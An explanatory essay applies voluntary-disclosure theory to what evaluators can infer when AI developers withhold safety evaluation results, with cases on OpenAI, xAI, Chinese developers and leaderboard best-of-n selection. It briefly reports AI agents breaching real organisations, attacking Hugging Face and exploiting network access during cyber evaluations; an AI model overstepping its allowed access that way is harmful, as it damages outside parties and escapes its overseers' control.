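# What an evaluator can infer when an AI developer refuses to report evaluation results

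## The inference problem and the concepts it uses

AI developers run tests, called model evaluations, on their models before and after release. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much of a cyberattack a model can carry out without human help. Others measure safety performance, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request. The developer that runs a test often decides who sees the result. Outside testers, regulators, customers and researchers must then judge the model from whatever the developer has reported, which is sometimes nothing. Economists have studied this situation since about 1980, mostly with firms and investors, and their theory of voluntary disclosure provides most of the tools for working out how strong a missing result is as evidence.

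Suppose that an outside tester writes to a developer a week before a launch and asks for one number: the share of tasks in the developer's internal cyberattack test that the new model completed. The developer confirms that it has the request and replies that it does not share the figure. Before writing, the tester put the chance of a bad result at one in five. What should the tester think now? (The case is invented. The real ones are messier.)

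The developer's reply is a refusal, meaning silence after a specific request that the developer received and could have answered. Silence is broader and covers any absence of a result. Many public disputes concern only silence. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Its major releases since then have carried no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. The missing tiers are silence, and they would become a refusal if somebody asked OpenAI for them and it declined.

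### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio of silence

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, and its odds form is the easiest to use by hand. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For a refused result the rule is:

*odds of a bad result after silence = odds of a bad result before × likelihood ratio of silence*

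The likelihood ratio of silence is the probability of silence if the result is bad, divided by the probability of silence if the result is good. Suppose the tester is sure that a developer would hide a bad result and thinks it would hide a good one half the time. The ratio is then 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the tester initially put the probability of a bad result at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, silence doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a probability of one third. The same answer comes from counting developers. Of 100 such developers, 20 have bad results and all of them stay silent, while 80 have good results and 40 of those stay silent, so 20 of the 60 silent developers have bad results.

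The probability is only one third, even though the developer in this example never reports a bad result, because good results were four times as common to begin with and half of those go unreported too. If only 5% of developers with good results refused to report them, the ratio would be 20 and the probability would rise to 83%. If all of them refused, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%. Two people who agree that a developer would hide a bad result can therefore still disagree widely about how strongly its refusal suggests one, because they have different estimates of how often developers refuse when the result is good.

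Silence is therefore evidence about the result exactly when the probability of silence depends on the result. A reported White House request concerning the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, is close to a case where it does not. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relied on reporting by Politico, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". AISI was missing access to the models rather than a finished result, but the same reasoning applies. If the official's account is complete, a model would have been withheld from AISI whether its results were excellent or terrible. The ratio is therefore 1, and AISI should not change its opinion of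 either company's model. Neither company had confirmed the story when ITPro published it.

A reason that applies equally to good and bad results does not always bring the ratio down to 1, however. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an outside evaluator may not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. The companies' stated worry is trade secrets, and a report full of good results can contain as many of those as a report full of bad ones. But consent is a decision. A developer that gives it more readily for flattering reports pushes the ratio above 1 under the very same clause. (Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information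 but does not seek approval over the full text.)

The missing OpenAI tiers fall somewhere in between. OpenAI left out all four, including the one for cyber offense, although it had already announced under an older framework that its Astra model had reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk. Since that news was already public, a wish to hide it is a poor explanation for leaving out the cyber tier. This makes it more likely that the tiers are missing for some reason unrelated to their content, which should also lower the ratio for the loss-of-control tier, though it is hard to say by how much. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI had published no substitute for that tier.

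The ratio can also drop below 1. A developer that fears copying by competitors may be most likely to withhold its best results, and its silence is then weak evidence that the results are good.

### From good and bad to a number

So far, a "bad" result could be a high score or a low one. A score of 90% is alarming on a cyberattack test but may be reassuring on a test of refusing harmful requests. To keep the arithmetic readable, higher scores are better for the developer from here on, unless the text states otherwise. A model that completed 70% of the attack tasks therefore scores 30. "Better for the developer" means better to the evaluator whose opinion the developer is trying to raise. A customer looking for a strong hacking tool would prefer a lower score on this scale.

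When results are on a scale, the evaluator needs an expected score as well as a probability. The silence belief, written P, is the score the evaluator expects given that the developer stays silent. To compute it, the evaluator needs the developer's reporting rule, which is the probability of silence at each possible result. For example, suppose the possible scores are 20, 50 and 80, all equally likely, and the developer stays silent about them with probability 100%, 50% and 20% (these figures, and all those that follow, are invented). Weighting each score by its probability of silence and dividing by the sum of those probabilities gives (20 + 25 + 16) ÷ 1.7, or about 36. Without the silence, the evaluator would have expected 50.

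One constraint holds whatever the reporting rule. Before the developer acts, the evaluator's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates that the evaluator may end up with, each weighted by its probability. Writing r for the probability of a report:

*estimate before = r × average reported result + (1 − r) × P*

If a report would raise the evaluator's estimate on average, then silence must lower it, because the current estimate must equal the average of the estimates after a report and after silence, weighted by the probability of each. An evaluator therefore cannot consistently believe that a report would probably have been encouraging and that its absence is no evidence at all.

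The same equation determines how far the estimate has to fall. Suppose the estimate beforehand is 60. If developers report 90% of the time and the reported results average 62, then P is 42. If they report only 10% of the time and the reported results average 78, then P is 58. When nearly all developers report, a refusal implies a steep drop even if the reported results are only slightly better than the prior estimate, but when few report, a refusal is almost uninformative even if the reported results are very good. This is one reason an industry's reporting customs matter when an evaluator interprets a single refusal.

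### The disclosure game

So far the reporting rule has been taken as given, but game theory offers a way to derive it from what the developer wants. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) set out a general version of this approach for a manager who faces investors, and note that it fits any informed sender who discloses selectively to raise a receiver's expectations.

The result, x, and the disclosure cost, c, are first drawn at random. The disclosure cost is whatever the developer loses by reporting, such as a trade secret, apart from any effect on the evaluator's estimate of the result. The developer sees both values, while the evaluator knows only how likely the various values are. The developer then either reports the result, which it cannot falsify, or stays silent. Finally, the evaluator estimates the result. The evaluator wants the estimate to be accurate. The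 developer wants it to be high, and its payoff is the estimate, minus c if it reported. Reporting therefore gives the developer x − c and silence gives it P, the evaluator's estimate when nothing is reported, so the developer reports whenever x is at least P + c.

An equilibrium is a pair, a silence belief and a reporting rule, in which each fits the other. The developer does as well as it can given P, and P is the true average result among developers who stay silent under that rule. Bertomeu and colleagues put both conditions into one equation:

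*P = the expected value of x, given that x is less than P + c*

P appears on both sides of the equation because the evaluator's belief determines which developers stay silent, and the correct belief depends on which developers those are.

Some beliefs fail this test at once. Let scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, let reporting cost nothing, and let the evaluator treat a silent developer as an average one, with P at 50. Every developer above 50 then reports. Those who remain silent average 25, and the evaluator is wrong about them. (Correcting P to 25 only moves the problem down the scale, and the chain of reasoning that starts here is unravelling, by which every developer except the one with the worst result prefers to report.)

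The tester's example, however, can be an equilibrium. Score a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0, and suppose the developer's lawyers forbid a report half the time, without looking at the result. One third of silent developers have bad results, so P is two thirds. A developer that is free to report and has a good result gets 1 by reporting, which is more than the two thirds it would get by staying silent. With a bad result it would get 0 by reporting, so it stays silent. The silent developers are then all those with bad results and half of those with good ones, as the tester assumed. In the terms of Bertomeu and colleagues, the disclosure cost is zero half the time and prohibitive the other half.

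This way of deriving the rule has two limitations. First, a game may have more than one equilibrium. Bertomeu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an equilibrium with strategic withholding exists even where full disclosure would also be an equilibrium, and they need a further principle to choose between them. Second, an equilibrium presupposes a developer that compares payoffs and picks the larger. An evaluator can still apply Bayes' rule to a developer without a utility function, because the rule requires only the probability of silence at each result, however the developer's behaviour comes about.

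### Verifiable results, costly signals and cheap talk

The game assumed that a developer can withhold a result but cannot falsify one it reports. Economists call such a result verifiable. A test score is nearly verifiable if the evaluator can read the transcripts or rerun the test. The law can also discourage false reports. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office may send providers of certain AI systems a "simple" request for information, which they need not answer, though an incorrect or misleading answer can bring a fine. General-purpose models come under a separate article, and requests to their providers must also include a warning about fines for false or incomplete information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the first of these,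 in August 2026, was titled "Simple request for information". A fine makes a false report expensive but not impossible, so "verifiable" remains an idealisation here.

A costly signal is credible for another reason. In Michael Spence's 1973 account of education, a degree persuades employers because able students find it easier to get, even if it teaches nothing useful. If a degree adds 10 to a worker's wages, and the effort of getting it is equivalent to losing 6 in wages for an able student and 12 for a weak one, only the able student gains from getting it. Employers can then infer ability from the degree without testing students themselves. A developer that delays a launch for months of outside testing may be sending a signal of this kind, if the delay would hurt a developer with a poor model more.

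A statement is cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, commits nobody to anything, and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want roughly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a slightly biased sender can credibly indicate which of a few broad bands the truth lies in. The developer in the disclosure game is much less likely to convey information this way, because it wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is. If the words "our model did well" raised the evaluator's estimate, developers with bad results would use them too, and the evaluator would have to ignore them. OpenAI's statement that it is confident of its compliance is close to cheap talk in this sense, because it is compatible with good tiers, bad tiers, or no tiers at all.

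Unravelling belongs to verifiable results because it needs a developer that can prove that it is better than the silent average, with a proof that no worse developer can copy. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a paper from 2019, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019)

 credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both writing in 1981, with the result for a sender who can prove any true claim. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) states two further conditions: disclosure costs nothing, and the receiver knows that the sender has the information. Cheap talk offers no proof at all. A costly signal offers one at a price, and Spence's setting also has equilibria in which nobody pays that price and employers learn nothing from a missing degree.

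Such an outcome is an example of pooling, in which senders with different information behave alike, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. If every developer stays silent, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 and the evaluator's estimate does not change. In separating, senders with different information behave differently, and the evaluator can infer the result from the behaviour. The tester's example combines the two, since a report proves a good result, while silence follows every bad result and half of the good ones.

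Pooling can survive even when results are verifiable and reporting is free. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies a seller with hard evidence of a product's quality, and cites earlier findings that full unravelling may fail when the receiver's response changes in steps. The response of a regulator that can only approve or block a model changes in this way. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the regulator approves any model with an expected score of at least 40. If all developers stay silent, the regulator expects a score of 50 and approves every model, so no developer gains by reporting. If the threshold is 60 instead, this pooling fails because developers scoring 60 or above have to report to win approval, and those who stay silent average 30.

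## Establishing what was withheld and whether a result exists

The disclosure game assumes that the developer has a result and that the evaluator knows one exists, but real cases are rarely so clear. When a developer releases a model without a safety report, an outsider cannot tell whether it is hiding a score, never ran the test, is still checking the numbers, or has shared them confidentially with a government office. These explanations imply different likelihood ratios, so the evaluator should rule out as many as possible before calculating anything.

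### Questions to settle before any inference

The evaluator should first check whether anybody asked for the result. If nobody did, the developer may not have made any decision about it. The request also has to be specific. If a tester asks for "your safety results", the developer can send a blog post, and the tester will not know whether the developer withheld anything.

A public commitment can partly substitute for a request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, several developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Fortune, signatories promised to disclose what their models can do and to be transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes. A signatory knows that readers expect a report on each major model, so its silence is more likely to be deliberate than the silence of a company that promised nothing. That silence is still weaker evidence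 than a refusal, because the commitments don't specify any particular test.

Next, did the developer run the test? General statements settle very little here. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, as reported in Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Yet Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the company did any safety testing on its V3.2 model. An essay on LessWrong, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, passes on an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does test for dangerous capabilities before each release and simply does not mention it. If the claim is true, DeepSeek has results and keeps them to itself. If it is false, there may be nothing to withhold. (Even then the silence could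 mean something, since a developer that expects a bad score has a reason not to run the test.)

A developer may have a result that is not final. It may have tested an earlier version of the model, or tested the model before adding safeguards, and may reasonably object that the result does not describe the released model. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers report, records whether a company ran its last round of safety tests on the version it released. Calling a result preliminary is a good explanation for a delay of a few weeks, but a poor one if the delay lasts a year or the developer quotes other preliminary scores in its launch announcement.

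The evaluator then has to find out who is free to publish the result. An outside assessor that holds it may have signed a contract that gives the developer the final say. Export law can also restrict disclosure. Under a US rule that Lawfare explains, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the rule can cover evaluation results that contain controlled biological information. This could explain missing transcripts, but it is a weaker explanation for a missing percentage, which need not reveal any biological information.

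Governments can also redirect results. The Chinese developer Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules on disclosing vulnerabilities explain this change at least as well as embarrassment about the findings does, but someone who saw only that the page was gone might assume embarrassment.

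An evaluator also needs to know whether a law requires publication and whether the developer has already shared the result privately. Silence is usually stronger evidence of a bad result when the law requires publication, because a developer with a good result has little reason to break the law to hide it. Private disclosure shows that a result exists, which rules out the innocent explanation that there is nothing to report, but it gives the public no information about the score.

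An evaluator can use the answers to sort cases of nondisclosure into six kinds. The kinds can overlap, since a developer that refuses a request has often also published part of the result.

| Kind of silence | What the evaluator has established | What the silence may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | The developer has no result | Nothing about an actual score, but possibly something about the score that the developer expected |
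| Unreported test | A result exists and the developer has not published it | A bad result, to the extent that this developer normally publishes good ones |
| Late report | The result appeared after the model's release | Why the developer waited, and what prompted it to publish |
| Partial report | Some tests, scores or versions are public | Worse results among the missing parts |
| Contractual or legal bar | Somebody else controls publication, or a rule prevents it | Nothing about the score, if the bar applies whatever the result is |
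| Refusal | The developer received a specific request, could have answered it, and did not | More than the other kinds, unless the developer refuses all such requests |

### The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Its report, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, covers 857 models that these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. As The Indian Express reported, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine of the 31, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available by launch. For 813 releases SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all. (That leaves 13 releases that fall into neither group, and the press accounts do not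 explain them.)

These figures depend on what counts as a disclosure. According to Arab48, the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's release date and licence, and searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a number or a substantive finding about a named model as a disclosure, on subjects such as harmful outputs, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. They did not count a statement that the developer had trained the model to be safe or had evaluated it. They also did not apply a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions.

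SemiAnalysis warned that where it found no result, the developer may still have tested the model in private. The 813 releases are therefore an unknown mix of untested models and models with unreported tests. The firm also advised against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and count versions differently. A developer that tested one large model and then released nine smaller versions of it would appear in the data with one reported result and nine missing ones.

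The documents available at launch were often thin as well. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that only four of the nine described how safely the model behaved, and only three included tests of cyberattack capability or biological risk. GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of that kind. Its developer, Z.ai, had been opening up for some time. In August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited it with making, in little more than a month, two of the most significant moves on frontier safety by any Chinese developer. Even so, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

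How much can an evaluator conclude from one silent release in this group? If the group's habits are the only evidence, almost nothing. Suppose that all 857 models have results, that half of the results are good, and that the developers publish only good ones. About 428 models then have good results, and 31 of those results are public, so a good result stays private about 93% of the time. A bad one always does. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08, and silence raises the probability of a bad result from 50% to 52%. (The assumptions here are invented, and they are harsh on the developers.)

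An evaluator should not apply this ratio to every Chinese model. The 857 releases include minor versions and models from 2021, when few people expected a safety report, so a developer's newest and largest model needs a separate estimate. Age does not fully explain the missing results, because Antipov also reports that 93% of reasoning models, a recent type that works through a problem at length before answering, had no published safety result. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count cannot show how unusual the Chinese companies are.

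### Grok 4 and other late reports

An evaluator may need to reclassify a developer's silence as new information comes in. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and test results. Fortune asked xAI whether a card existed or would be published, and received no answer. The question was specific, but it was about whether a document existed, not about a score. At that point, an outsider had to seriously consider that xAI might have no results to report.

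Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, then denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results. Anyone who believed him could conclude that xAI had tested the model and not reported the results. But he could have written the same post whatever the scores were, so it wasn't evidence of how the model had scored. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

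xAI published a model card dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release. In it the company reported tests of harmful requests, hijacking by hidden instructions, dishonesty and political bias, together with tests of knowledge that could help somebody carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. On a test of practical virology problems, Grok 4 scored about 60%, where expert virologists average about 22%. xAI also described filters that it had put on questions about biological and chemical weapons.

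A high score on the virology test is worrying, so anyone who took the July silence as a sign of worrying results would have been right about that test. But this does not show that the score caused the silence. Competing models had already beaten the virologists by then, and a company in a hurry may publish its card late regardless of its contents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) noted that xAI and Z.ai had both shared more about their risk assessments than they had by the previous edition. Its reviewers still found that the industry's disclosures neglected important categories of risk.

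A developer can defer a report without refusing one, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. In the meantime it said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although the public could already use it. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model and did not need one. Longterm Wiki lists both releases as failures of transparency.

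Both companies chose these labels themselves, and neither label has a fixed meaning, so an evaluator cannot assume that the companies applied them without looking at the results. The evaluator can check whether the developer previously used the same label for models of similar importance and still published their cards, which would make the label a weaker explanation for a missing card.

In 2026, some late disclosures contained bad news. In July, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Hugging Face had already made the attack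 public. Colville points out that no comprehensive US federal law required either developer to disclose such incidents publicly.

These disclosures had different triggers from an ordinary late model card. OpenAI could no longer keep the attack secret, and Anthropic's evaluations had affected outsiders who might have spoken up. To learn from a late report, an evaluator therefore needs to know what prompted it. Developers tend to disclose bad results when news of an incident gets out. If nobody outside the developer knows about a test, the developer can wait until it has good results to report, until safeguards have improved the score, or until a newer model has made the old one unimportant.

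Late reports are therefore a self-selected sample, and they can badly misrepresent the results that stay private. Suppose developers release 100 models without results, of which 50 would score 80 and 50 would score 20. Over the next year, they publish 15 of the high scores and five of the low ones. The published scores average 65, while the 80 models still unreported average about 46. Estimating the missing scores from the late reports would give a figure almost 19 points too high, even though every published score was accurate.

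An error of this type could be large in the Chinese data. Antipov reports that 16 models received results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. (He does not account for the other six of the 31.) These 16 are about 2% of the releases that had no result at launch. The median covers only releases that eventually received a result, so it does not mean that an evaluator who waits 42 days has an even chance of seeing one.

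### Partial reports and the best of several attempts

A developer that publishes some evaluation results may still withhold the most important ones. It can report biological tests but leave out cyber tests, or report what the model knows about dangerous subjects but not whether the model can act on that knowledge. One company in the Future of Life Institute's comparison gave numbers for four biology and chemistry benchmarks, while the entries for some of its competitors read "Not Mentioned". Omissions can be hard to notice when a document contains many numbers. Colville, who read the technical papers of Chinese developers, found accounts of agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none of an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment. This may be because no agent did so, or because the developers left such cases out.

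It is harder still to detect selection among several attempts at the same test. Suppose that a developer tests n variants of a model, that their scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that it reports only the best. The best score falls below a value t only if all n scores do, which happens with probability tⁿ. The expected best score is the area under 1 − tⁿ as t runs from 0 to 1:

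*expected best score = 1 − 1 / (n + 1) = n / (n + 1)*

This is 0.5 with one variant, 0.75 with three, and 0.9 with nine. The variants are equally good on average in all three cases.

An evaluator who knows n can also estimate the unreported scores from the best one. If the best of five scores is 0.9, the other four are spread evenly below it and average 0.45, so all five average 0.54. Without knowing n, the evaluator cannot tell this developer from one that tested a single variant and scored 0.9. The number of attempts is therefore part of the result, and a developer that omits it has made a partial report even if it publishes the winning score in full detail.

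If the variants really differ and the developer releases the best one, 0.9 is a fair description of the product. But if the differences are luck, the score is too high. Suppose a model's true score is 60 and each test run is equally likely to land anywhere within 10 points of it. The best of nine runs then averages 68. A developer who runs a safety test nine times and reports the run with the fewest failures makes the model look better in the same way. Variants that share most of their training tend to get similar scores, so their inflation is smaller than the formula suggests.

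*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. The leaderboard let some developers test models privately before release and did not require them to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. For 27 independent draws, the formula gives an expected best score of 0.96, although Meta's variants were surely not independent.

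The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much luck alone could affect a score, and the copies scored 17 points apart. They recommended that the leaderboard limit the number of private variants and stop developers from retracting scores. The leaderboard's operators disputed several findings and defended pre-release testing as useful to developers and users.

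In the Llama 4 case, Meta also advertised a high rank for an experimental version tuned for conversation, but people could download only a different version, which later ranked much lower. In April 2025, shortly before the study appeared, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer and announced changes to their policies. In September 2025 they began selling evaluations to developers and other companies. That probably means more private scores, so an evaluator who sees a leaderboard rank still has reason to ask how many variants the developer tried.

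### What the law requires developers to publish

As of December 2026, the most direct duty to publish comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

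A developer can meet this duty and still leave many results unreported. The law requires summaries, so a developer can comply without publishing the score on each test. It covers assessments that the developer carries out under its own published safety framework, so a developer that promises fewer assessments has fewer to summarise. The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, depends on OpenAI having announced that it would assign them. Results on subjects such as political bias fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

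SB 53 also lets developers make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A marked redaction therefore shows an evaluator that withheld information exists. If a report contains neither a result nor a redaction, the developer may not have run the assessment, may have summarised it too briefly, or may have broken the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might be willing to pay to hide a very bad result.

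Under the European Union's rules on general-purpose models, most results go to regulators. Providers must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of the most capable models, which the law classifies as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

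Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk, and they publish a summary when necessary to assess or reduce such risks. They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. A European customer who finds no public result therefore cannot conclude that the developer has concealed it from the authorities. The Commission's first formal request to the provider of a general-purpose model, in August 2026, may also produce an answer that the public never sees.

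New York's RAISE Act imposes no duty to publish until 1 January 2027, so a developer that stays silent before then does not break it. Legislators amended the act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its transparency reports and its allowance for redactions. But New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California normally gives 15 days. Like California's law, the act will let developers summarise their results, so an evaluator will have to ask separately for the underlying numbers.

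### Results that only a government has seen

Chinese developers must file public-facing models with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the regulator mainly wants to know whether a model will produce forbidden political content. A filing therefore shows that some testing took place, but is poor evidence that anyone tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that the filing registry generally tracks families of models, not individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models both come under a single entry for "DeepSeek", so an evaluator cannot use that entry to establish that the company tested either one.

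The United States has an even less visible arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework by the start of August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part.

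This leaves an evaluator unable to answer several of the earlier questions. If a developer says nothing about a federal review, it may have declined to take part, passed easily, or received a warning. Even a leaked list of participants would not settle much, because outsiders do not know which tests the framework contains or what standard a model has to meet. CBS News describes the absence of a duty to publish, not a ban on publishing, so a developer's silence might still be its own choice. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether it restricts what companies may reveal.

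OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". This shows that OpenAI took part for that model, but it does not reveal a score, since "productive" could describe a review with any outcome. His statement is also little evidence about developers that have not mentioned a review, because a company can take part without saying so. An evaluator could ask one of those developers whether it submitted its model, which tests the government ran, and whether anything prevents it from sharing the results.

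## Full unravelling as the benchmark case

Suppose everybody knows that the developer ran the test, that the result is final, and that no contract or law prevents a report. If reporting is also free and the developer wants to look as good as possible, then in equilibrium its silence means that it has the worst result on the scale, however good a result the evaluator had expected. Economists call this full unravelling. Bertomeu and colleagues treat it as the special case of their disclosure game in which nothing impedes reporting.

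### Five possible scores

Suppose a test gives each model a whole-number score from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If every developer stays silent, the silence belief P is the average score, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 then does better by reporting, because the evaluator will believe a verifiable score. The evaluator expects a 3 from a developer with a 3 whether or not it reports, so we can assume it stays silent for now. The silent developers then have scores of 1, 2 or 3, so P should fall to 2. A developer with a 3 now gains by reporting, which lowers P to 1.5, and then a developer with a 2 gains by reporting too.

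| Scores of the silent developers | Silence belief P | Scores worth reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A developer with a score of 1 gets 1 whether it reports or not, so the theory doesn't predict which it will do. The evaluator learns the score in both cases.

The rows of the table are steps in an argument, and no time passes between them. Each developer decides once, and a developer with a 2 reports immediately because it can work out where the argument ends. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) described this pattern with examples from the labour market. When buyers pay for average quality, sellers of above-average quality dislike the price, so certification "unravels from the top down".

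*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or withholds it. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the truth. The game has only one sequential equilibrium, which is roughly an equilibrium in which both players would also respond sensibly to unexpected moves. In it, every sender with a number above 1 shows it, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1.

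The scores do not have to be equally likely. Suppose that 96% of models score 5 and that 1% score each of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Before hearing anything, the evaluator expects 4.9. Developers with a 5 gain by reporting, which leaves a group that averages 2.5, so those with a 4 or a 3 report next, and finally those with a 2. Silence therefore takes the estimate all the way from 4.9 to 1. The likelihood ratio of silence is infinite here, because developers with any other score are never silent, and no prior opinion of the developer can outweigh that. (Such a silence would also be very rare, since at most one developer in 100 would have a reason to be silent.)

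### The general proof

Working down the scale is convenient with five scores, but on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, the score the evaluator expects from a silent developer would fall from 50 to 25 to 12.5 and so on, without ever reaching 0. A proof by contradiction avoids these steps.

If the silent developers in an equilibrium had different results, the best of those results would be above their average, P. The developer with that result could get more than P by reporting it, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. All silent developers must therefore have the same result. That result must also be the worst possible one, because a developer with a lower result would gain by staying silent too.

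An equilibrium in which every developer reports is also possible. It requires the evaluator to assume the worst result if a developer unexpectedly reports nothing, since otherwise developers with that result would withhold it.

The equation that Bertomeu and colleagues use for the silence belief leads to the same conclusion. With a disclosure cost of zero it becomes:

*P = the expected value of x, given that x is less than P*

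The average of numbers below P is also below P, so the equation cannot hold if any developer has a result below P. P must therefore be at the bottom of the scale.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a single seller whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. He chose these conditions because they give a seller the most reason to mislead. He argues by contradiction that even this seller would not make the same statement about a good product and a bad one. If it did, customers would pay a price between the two values, and the seller would earn more on the good product by revealing its exact quality. Grossman presents this as a generalisation of a result he and Oliver Hart published in 1980 in an article on disclosure laws and takeover bids.

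Grossman's question was partly legal. If sellers reveal everything voluntarily, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. By the same reasoning, California's requirement that AI developers publish summaries of their risk assessments would be redundant if they met all of his assumptions.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gives a different proof. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the quantity the buyer purchases. He can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium the buyer's estimate of the product is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so they can never be too high either. In the five-score example, the developers must receive estimates of at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The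 evaluator's estimates must average 3, the same as the actual scores, so no developer can receive an estimate above its actual score.

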